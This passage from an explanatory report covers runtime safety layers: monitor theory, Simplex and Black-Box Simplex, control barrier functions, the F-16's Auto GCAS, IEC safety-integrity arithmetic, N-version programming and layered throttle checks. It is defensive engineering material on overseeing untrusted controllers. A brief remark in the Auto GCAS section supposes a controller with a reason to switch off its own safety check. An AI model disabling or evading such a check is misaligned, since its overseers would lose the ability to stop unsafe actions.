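Adding a deadline turns the stronger rule into a safety property, since the violation now happens when the deadline passes. The monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program. The Virginia reactor's once-per-second rule for the regulating rod is an example. A monitor that can only stop the control program would cause the violation it was supposed to prevent.

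Schneider also observes that forbidding more behaviour never breaks a safety property. A monitor that stopped every program immediately would therefore enforce every safety property, so a proof that a kernel enforces its limits does not show that the machine remains useful.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Schneider thought that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one was not materially different from stopping the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors can enforce more policies when they have more freedom to alter a program's actions, in this case by holding actions back and adding their own.

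Suppose a policy requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce this, because a program that has not yet performed an audit may still do so later. A monitor that can hold back actions reports to the program that each action has succeeded, but stores it instead. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases all the stored actions together, much as a database completes a transaction. The monitor does not make the program perform the audit, but if the audit never happens, none of the stored actions takes effect.

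Ligatti and colleagues showed that this method works for every safety property that a computer can check and that allows a program to do nothing. It also works for some rules that require something to happen eventually, roughly those where any acceptable run that goes on forever keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable. The method can fail for the rule that a program must eventually close every file or other resource it opens. A program could always open the next resource before closing the last, so the monitor might never be able to release the stored actions.

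The method also requires actions that can be delayed. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, observe how the program uses the reply, and then decide whether to send the email, because there is no reply until it is sent. The monitor also cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Many commands to motors, valves and brakes depend on timing in this way, so adding actions is often more useful in machines than delaying them.

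Basin (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events, such as the passing of time, that it can only observe. A safety layer cannot prevent a deadline from arriving, but it can act beforehand if it has its own timer and its own access to the actuator. At the Virginia reactor, such a layer could order a shutdown if the control program had not adjusted the regulating rod in time. The layer would have to start the shutdown early enough for it to take effect, or it would commit a fault of omission itself.

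## How does the safety layer decide when to step in?

A safety layer has to act before the machine reaches a limit, because moving machines have momentum and actuators take time to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no command can prevent the crash.

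The layer therefore needs a stricter test than whether the machine is within its limits. It has to check whether the machine is in the *recoverable set*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The car is within its limit but outside this set.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and its fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

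20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

At 10 metres per second it would need only 8.3 metres. The minimum distance changes with speed, so the edge of the recoverable set is a curve.

Braking starts after a delay, while the monitor reads its sensors and does its calculation and the brakes build up pressure. If the delay is 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers another 2 metres, so the layer has to step in 35.3 metres from the wall. If it is 0.5 seconds, the distance is 43.3 metres. The delay also has to include the interval between checks, because the vehicle may cross the edge of the set just after a check.

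These figures assume that the vehicle holds its speed until the brakes act. If the controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second, the vehicle reaches 21.5 metres per second and needs a total of 48.9 metres to stop. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst command the controller could send.

They also have to allow for weaker braking. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If the layer steps in at 35.3 metres, the vehicle hits the wall at 11.5 metres per second, more than half its original speed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee calculated from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it. One remedy is to include a range of disturbances in the model and require the fallback to work for all of them. This makes the recoverable set smaller, so the layer steps in earlier.

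Engineers can find the recoverable set in two ways. For a simple machine, they can calculate it in advance, as with the braking formula, and the monitor then only has to compare the current state with the result. For a complicated machine, this calculation may take too much computation or may find only a small part of the true set. Engineers can instead have the machine simulate the fallback from its current state while it is running. This method only has to predict one manoeuvre and adapts more easily when the surroundings change, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

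The simulated manoeuvre also has to end with the machine in a state where it can safely stay. A car can park, an aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours. Otherwise, a manoeuvre that is safe throughout a ten-second simulation could still lead to a crash soon after.

### Simplex: switching to a verified fallback

Simplex, the architecture that Sha and colleagues developed for replacing controllers in a running plant, applies this test at regular intervals. Its *advanced controller* performs well but is unverified. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, which is usually slower or less efficient but has been proved safe. The *decision module*, which engineers must also verify, decides which controller runs the machine.

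A typical version works like this:

1. At each check, the decision module reads the machine's state and the advanced controller's command.
2. It calculates where that command would take the machine by the next check.
3. If the resulting state is in the recoverable set, the module passes the command on.
4. If it is not, the module gives control to the baseline controller.
5. The baseline controller keeps control until the machine meets a condition for switching back.

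Suppose the vehicle is 36 metres from the wall, the module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes act instantly. The advanced controller commands the vehicle to continue at 20 metres per second. That would leave it 34 metres away at the next check, more than the 33.3 metres it needs to stop, so the module allows the command. At the next check, the same command would leave the vehicle 32 metres away, which is too close. The module blocks it, and the baseline controller brakes. The vehicle stops about 70 centimetres from the wall.

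The module steps in before the vehicle reaches an unrecoverable state, by rejecting any command that would lead to one. The proof has the same form as Rushby's proof for a kernel. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, and every step keeps it in one, either because the module checked the command or because the baseline controller cannot take the vehicle out of the set of recoverable states.

If the advanced controller regains control as soon as its commands pass the check, it may immediately drive the machine toward the same hazard again. The machine can then alternate rapidly between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. To prevent this, engineers can make the fallback controller keep control for a fixed time, until the danger has passed, or until a person resets the system.

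*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a second, stricter region for this purpose. The baseline controller has to bring the robot into this "safer" region before the advanced controller can take over again. In one test, a drone flying repeatedly between four points under a commercially available autopilot overshot at high speed and strayed into areas marked as obstacles. The autopilot was safe for most of the flight, so replacing it with a cautious controller would have made the drone much slower just to prevent a few unsafe moments. With SOTER, the drones stayed safe even when the researchers deliberately put bugs into the advanced controller. But the case study assumed fixed obstacles on a known map, no wind, and accurate estimates of the drone's position.

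### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan as it is needed

The verified baseline controller is often the hardest part of Simplex to build. Engineers have a standard method for machines whose behaviour follows linear equations, but no direct method for most others. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for one. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under computer control.) Their decision module does not rely on a proof that the baseline controller works from every state. It checks one particular recovery plan at a time and always keeps a safe one in storage:

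1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be wrong, writes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the machine or its surroundings are uncertain, the module calculates all the states that the plan could lead to.
4. If the whole plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
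5. The module carries out the next command in the stored plan.

When the vehicle is 36 metres from the wall, the first plan is to continue for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. This takes 35.3 metres, so the module stores the plan and lets the vehicle continue. At the next check, the vehicle is 34 metres from the wall, and a new plan to continue for 0.1 seconds before braking would again need 35.3 metres. The module rejects the new plan and follows the stored one, whose next command is to brake. It would also have braked if the baseline controller had crashed or proposed something absurd at that moment.

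Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with one safe plan and the decision module accepts only plans that are safe indefinitely. As they point out, a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. They therefore proved a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it sends only recoverable commands, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

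The method needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to check each plan in time. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues timed the checks for seven simulated robots on a laptop. The checks took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and about 2 milliseconds with outside disturbances. If checks often ran out of time, the machine would stay safe but perform badly.

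Performance suffered for another reason when the researchers added more robots. The robots started on the edge of a circle and had to reach the opposite side without colliding. Whenever a proposed plan was unsafe for any pair, all the robots followed the stored plan, which moved them out of the circle. The advanced controller then took over again and sent them back in, and the cycle repeated. With 12 robots, 8% reached their destinations on average, and with 13 or more, none did.

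Sheikhi and colleagues then changed the decision module to move robots to the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan was safe. The success rate rose to 99% with 12 robots and 94% with 13, but fell to 59% with 16.

### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

Simplex gives full control to one of two controllers. A filter based on a *control barrier function* instead adjusts the requested command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

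Engineers first describe the safe set with a function *h* of the machine's state *x*:

h(x) ≥ 0

The value of *h* is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, so it measures how much margin is left. The machine stays in the set if *h* never falls below zero. To ensure this, the filter limits how fast *h* can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The engineers choose the function α, which must be zero when *h* is zero and increase with *h*. The machine may therefore use up its margin quickly while it has plenty, more slowly as the margin shrinks, and not at all when none is left.

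Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimization problem. Among the commands *u* that the actuators can carry out, it finds the one closest to the requested command:

minimize ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

If the requested command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

In the braking example, let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed. A suitable function is

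h = d − v²/12

which is the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked fully now. If the vehicle accelerates at *a*, the margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 + a/6)

Suppose the engineers choose α(h) = h, so that the margin may shrink each second at a rate no greater than its current size. Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ 6(h/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, and leaving out reaction time, the filter allows the following:

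| Distance to wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 | 30 | 3 |
| 53.3 | 20 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 43.3 | 10 | −3 (half braking) |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6 (full braking) |

If the controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter starts to brake gently at 53.3 metres and brakes harder as the margin shrinks. Simplex would not have intervened until about 34 metres, and would then have braked fully. Engineers can bring the filter closer to this behaviour by letting the margin shrink faster. At four times the rate, the filter starts braking at 38.3 metres and brakes more abruptly.

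Finding a suitable *h* is the main difficulty. The distance to the wall does not work on its own, because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration the controller is requesting now. The condition therefore does not restrict the command. The function must also account for speed. To do this for a complicated machine, engineers generally have to compute a recoverable set first.

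The optimization can also have no solution when safety conditions conflict with what the actuators can do, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For example, a braking limit that protects standing passengers could conflict with the need to avoid the wall. They derived tests that engineers can run in advance to find where a solution exists, but only for linear systems. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller alongside the barrier function for cases in which the filter finds no solution.

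Hobbs and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulation. A vehicle started at rest near an obstacle, and its controller commanded full acceleration towards the obstacle. Simplex switched from full acceleration to full braking at the last moment. The barrier filters reduced the acceleration gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the edge of the recoverable set. Gradual changes are easier on machinery and passengers, but a barrier filter needs more computation and a model for calculating rates of change. Simplex can use a fallback that operators recognize and engineers have tested separately.

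Designers can combine features of both. Some industrial filters use a precomputed safe set and typically intervene only at its edge. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns such a set into a barrier function with a single setting for how strongly the filter intervenes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions on a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 research jet.

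### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it, and it entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, which can drain blood from the brain, and they can also become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target.

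Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a Simplex system that simulates its fallback in flight. The advanced controller is the pilot. The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path touches the terrain or a buffer above it, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

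The system tests the recovery path, not the aircraft's current path, so a pilot can dive steeply at the ground without triggering it as long as a pull-up would still work. The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre rather than computing the best escape for each situation, because engineers could verify a fixed one beforehand and pilots already knew it from training.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

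The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, it does not activate during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it does not activate during landing. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off. The pilot can also select a mode for low-level flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

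Auto GCAS ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities, and Hobbs and colleagues write that this order proved critical to its acceptance. The order also makes Auto GCAS weaker than a safety kernel in the strict sense, because the pilot can switch off the check. That is reasonable for a pilot who wants to survive and needs help mainly when unconscious or confused, but not for a controller that might have a reason to disable the check.

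### Early intervention and false trips

The more a safety layer allows for slow reactions or weak brakes, the earlier it steps in, and it will sometimes interrupt a controller that was doing nothing wrong. Suppose a driver approaches the wall at 20 metres per second, begins braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, and would stop just short of it without help. A layer that assumes full braking of 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds steps in only in the last 24 centimetres. A more cautious layer assumes a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of half a second. It brakes fully 24 metres from the wall, while the vehicle is still travelling at 12 metres per second.

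A safety layer that steps in late might let the vehicle crash on a wet road, but one that steps in early enough to prevent this would annoy careful drivers on a dry road. Changing the threshold alone reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Better sensors and faster brakes ease this trade-off because they reduce the uncertainty the layer has to allow for.

The right balance between missed dangers and false trips depends on how much harm a false trip does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with an elevator door, which should almost never fail to detect a person in its way and does little harm if it reopens needlessly. A fighter jet that pulls up needlessly ruins whatever the pilot was doing. It may also make pilots distrust the system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

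Engineers call such interventions "nuisances". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that specialists agree that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", meaning it comes late and then acts hard. To quantify the timing, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated the timing and their anxiety. For each recovery, the researchers measured how many more seconds the pilot could have waited before the aircraft would have scraped the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

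Auto GCAS has a window of 1.5 seconds in which to act. If it acts earlier, pilots may stop trusting it, and if it acts later, the aircraft hits the ground. At 400 knots a jet covers about 300 metres in that time, so the window is usable only because the system has an accurate terrain map and a good prediction of the recovery path. A system with poorer information would have to either act earlier, causing more unnecessary interventions, or act late, allowing more crashes.

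Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was also a response to false alarms, but it applied even when waiting would leave too little time for braking to work. Auto GCAS waits only while its fallback can still succeed.

### How well has it worked?

Before entering service, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights with no failures, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article.

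Counts of the pilots and aircraft it has saved since then differ slightly. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The Air Force's latest dated figure is from April 2022, when The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, based on information from the Air Force Safety Center. The head of Lockheed Martin Israel put the total at at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

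Whether an incident counts as a save is also partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what the pilot would have done without the system. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) reports that the Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. Even the lowest count is substantial, given that Shapiro reported that the Air Force expected in 2016 to save 10 pilots over the remaining life of its F-16 fleet. These counts leave out needless pull-ups, so they cannot show whether the system has met its designers' goal of avoiding them.

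Auto GCAS prevents only collisions with the ground. Mid-air collisions are the second largest category of F-16 accidents and cause about 24% of losses, according to AFRL. AFRL developed a system that protects against both and flight-tested it in 2017. It could not put the system into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for exchanging positions quickly enough.

Many aircraft also lack the existing system, Auto GCAS. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that it was on all active F-22s and nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As, but only about two-thirds of its F-16s. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*. The US Navy is about to start installing Auto GCAS on its Super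 Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Taiwan has had particular trouble with Auto GCAS because its older F-16s have analog flight controls and the system needs digital ones. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before radio calls from another pilot woke him. A month later another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reported that the defence minister hoped to begin installing the system by the end of 2026 and finish a year later. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system uses data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed.

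## How independent must the layer be, and how is independence measured?

A safety layer that shares a part with the system it guards can fail when that part fails. Auto GCAS, for example, depends on the F-16's mission computer. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. The process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots, has rules for preventing such failures and arithmetic for estimating the remaining risk.

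### Separate sensors, logic and valves

Consider a tank that fills with petrol from a pipeline. The plant's control system reads a level gauge, displays the level to the operators, and opens and closes the inlet valve. A second system, called a *safety instrumented system*, only has to stop the filling if the petrol rises too high. It has its own level sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve.

If the two systems shared a gauge and it stuck at half full, neither would detect the rising petrol. If they shared a logic unit, one crash would stop both. If they shared a valve and it jammed open, the safety system would detect the danger but could not stop the flow. Shared power supplies and other shared support equipment can cause the same problem.

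Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules. IEC 61508 covers safety functions in all kinds of electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, covers a safety instrumented system from specification and design through operation and maintenance (IEC, 2017).

Under both standards, engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function. They compare this with the frequency they are willing to tolerate, and the gap determines how reliable the function must be. IEC 61508 then requires the design to have a low enough calculated probability of dangerous failure and a minimum amount of redundancy. It also requires developers to follow methods strict enough to keep design errors out, because the calculation covers only parts that break at random.

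The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC (2026), Part 1 of the third edition will introduce required levels of independence for assessing a system's safety, and Part 2 will include new requirements on common-cause failures. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with its 2017 amendment, is still current and is part of the set of standards that IEC issued in February 2026 (IEC, 2026).

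### The probability of failure on demand

A high-level shutdown on a tank rarely has to act, so its most important number is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. A shutdown with a PFD of 0.01 fails to stop one in every hundred overfillings, so it makes spills 100 times rarer.

IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The standard limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that are needed at most once a year. For a function that works frequently or continuously, such as the speed limit in a motor drive, it instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

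| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents become rarer by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve. If the valve jams one time in 20, the function cannot exceed SIL 1, however good the sensor is.

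Suppose that a sensor, a logic unit and a valve form one channel, which suffers 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one in 114 years. "Dangerous" means that the failure would prevent a shutdown, and "undetected" means that nobody notices it until the next test. Technicians test the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero, and it grows to about 0.0088 just before the next one. The average is half of that. With λ for the failure rate and T for the time between tests:

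PFD = λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The channel therefore fails on about one demand in 230, which puts it in the range for SIL 2.

Now suppose the engineers add a second channel, and either one can stop the filling. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed is the square of the chance for one. Averaged over the year, this gives

PFD = (λT)²/3 ≈ 0.000026

or one demand in 39,000. (Multiplying the two averages gives 0.000019, which is too low because both channels are at their worst at the same time, just before the yearly test.) On paper, the second channel has raised the function from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

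Real channels have causes of failure in common. Both sensors may come from the same bad batch, sit in the same corrosive vapour or go through the hands of a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call the shared fraction of failures β. If β is 10%, then

PFD = βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3 ≈ 0.00044 + 0.00002 = 0.00046

The pair now fails on one demand in 2,200, about 18 times as often as two independent channels would. Shared causes account for roughly 95% of the total, so improving anything else has little effect:

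| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 |
| Two independent channels | 0.000026 |
| Two channels, 10% shared causes | 0.00046 |
| Three channels, 10% shared causes | 0.00044 |
| Two channels, 5% shared causes | 0.00024 |
| Two channels, 10% shared causes, tested twice a year | 0.00022 |

The third channel hardly helps, because a shared cause disables all three. How independent the channels must be depends on how much reliability engineers want to claim. For this pair to qualify for SIL 4, no more than about 1.7% of failures could have a shared cause.

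That fraction is the least certain number in the calculation. Good equipment rarely fails, especially two channels at once, so a single plant has almost no data on it. Engineers usually estimate β from experience and checklists of design features such as physical separation.

### Multiplying layers together

A plant usually has several protections against the same accident. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, describes how engineers combine them in a *layer of protection analysis*. They take the frequency of the event that starts the trouble and multiply it by each layer's probability of failure:

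accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose the tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years while the tank is filling. An alarm then warns the operator, but the alarm or the operator fails one time in ten. After that, the independent shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 spills per year

or one spill in 10,000 years. These numbers are invented, but real analyses often use round figures like them.

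The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. If the alarm reads the same gauge that has just stuck, it will not sound, even if it has passed every test. Its probability of failure in this accident is then 1, not 0.1, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

Jahanian writes that plants cannot always meet the independence condition, and that when engineers cannot ignore the dependencies, they should use other methods, such as *fault tree analysis*. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several layers share a gauge, its failure appears in the tree as one event, so the calculation does not count the gauge as several separate ones. The method takes special tools and expertise, and it covers only the connections the analysts have thought of.

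### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The arithmetic above suits parts that wear out or break at random, which software does not do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and stop only when someone changes the design. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as though failures were random, and argues that the attempt distracts from the design errors that cause them. If two channels run the same program, any bug in it is a shared cause of failure.

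One remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks up to 100 simulated radar echoes against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common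 set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have led two or more programs to fail on about 126 of the million cases, and three or more on fewer than one. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

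About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. The specification did not cause these mistakes. Shared faults appeared across both universities, so teaching at a single school does not explain them either. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults.

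In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of roughly 50. Multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes the programs fail independently, would give a factor of nearly 2,000.

The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show N-version programming to be useless, but they advised against relying on it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate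 statements about it.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no test can confirm independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need. Such a test would require watching a system for a billion hours, the problem Rushby described.

Two different programs can still be useful if the system has a safe state it can enter when they disagree, without determining which is right. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signals that turned red whenever two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 flap system that disconnected itself. The method fails when both programs are wrong in the same way.

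Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models make it easy to produce extra versions (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Because they all come from the same training, versions from one model might well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students. The same doubt applies when one AI model judges another.

### One simple core instead of several versions

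Lui Sha, who named the principle behind Simplex, thought that the money for extra versions was better spent elsewhere. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on his own, sets out the argument. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every project has a finite budget. A formula that fits these observations is

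R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. A team that writes three versions can spend only a third of the budget on each, which triples each version's failure rate.

Suppose the whole budget, spent on one complete version, would give a reliability of 90%. The formula then gives these results:

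| How the team spends its budget | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One complete version | 90% |
| Three complete versions that fail independently, with a majority vote | 82% |
| Half on a complete version, half on a core one-tenth as complex | 98% for the core |

The core does less than the complete version, but it does everything that safety requires. The slides use power steering as an example. The driver must never lose control of the wheels, so a mechanical connection guarantees that control. The complicated powered part makes steering lighter, and it can occasionally fail because light steering is only a matter of comfort.

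The core's advantage is smaller when one complete version would already be highly reliable. If that version would be 99% reliable, three independent versions reach 99.7% and the core 99.8%. At higher levels of reliability, the three versions can overtake the core, but only if they fail independently. The formula is also an assumption that nobody has confirmed by measurement. Sha's case is strongest where a small core can cover the safety requirements, because engineers can check it directly and do not have to estimate how often several large programs will fail together.

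### Three levels of checking in a car's throttle

Cars with an electronic throttle have no cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Software reads the pedal and a small motor moves the throttle valve, so a fault could make the car accelerate by itself. Carmakers use a layered check with much less duplication than a refinery would have. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, write that drive-by-wire systems have used it since the 1990s. A German industry working group standardized it under the name "E-Gas". It has three levels:

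1. The function level is the ordinary engine software, which reads the pedal and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
2. The monitoring level is separate software on the same processor. It calculates how much torque the pedal position permits and estimates how much the engine is producing. If the engine produces too much, this software limits or cuts its power.
3. The third level is a separate chip that checks the processor. It regularly sends the processor a question, and the processor has to work out the answer by running test data through its monitoring routines. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor, and a spring returns the valve to a nearly closed position.

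On its own, the second level would have the same weakness as the Therac-25's position check, which ran on the computer it was supposed to guard. If the processor starts to calculate wrongly, both the engine software and the torque check may go wrong. The chip covers this case without any information about driving or engines. It only has to store the right answers and have its own way of switching off the throttle.

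The chip cannot detect a wrong torque limit. If an engineer has set the limit too high, the processor will answer every question correctly and still allow too much power. A pedal sensor that reads too high can also give both software levels a wrong input, which is why such pedals normally have two sensors.

Engineers have also used the EGAS concept outside engine control. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, by nvdungx, draws on experience with a control unit that did not manage a combustion engine. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2022) calls the concept well trusted but advises designers to check whether it suits a new application's environment and time constraints.

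### The explosion at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had the separation a refinery engineer would look for, with a level gauge for the operators and an independent high-level switch to stop the filling. Both failed on the same night in December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account of the causes. The Competent Authority consisted of the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulated such sites in England and Wales.

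Unleaded petrol began to flow into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the screen in the control room showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. All three of the gauge's alarms used its reading, so none sounded. The switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and set off a separate alarm. It did neither, and at 05:37 petrol started to spill from the roof of the tank.

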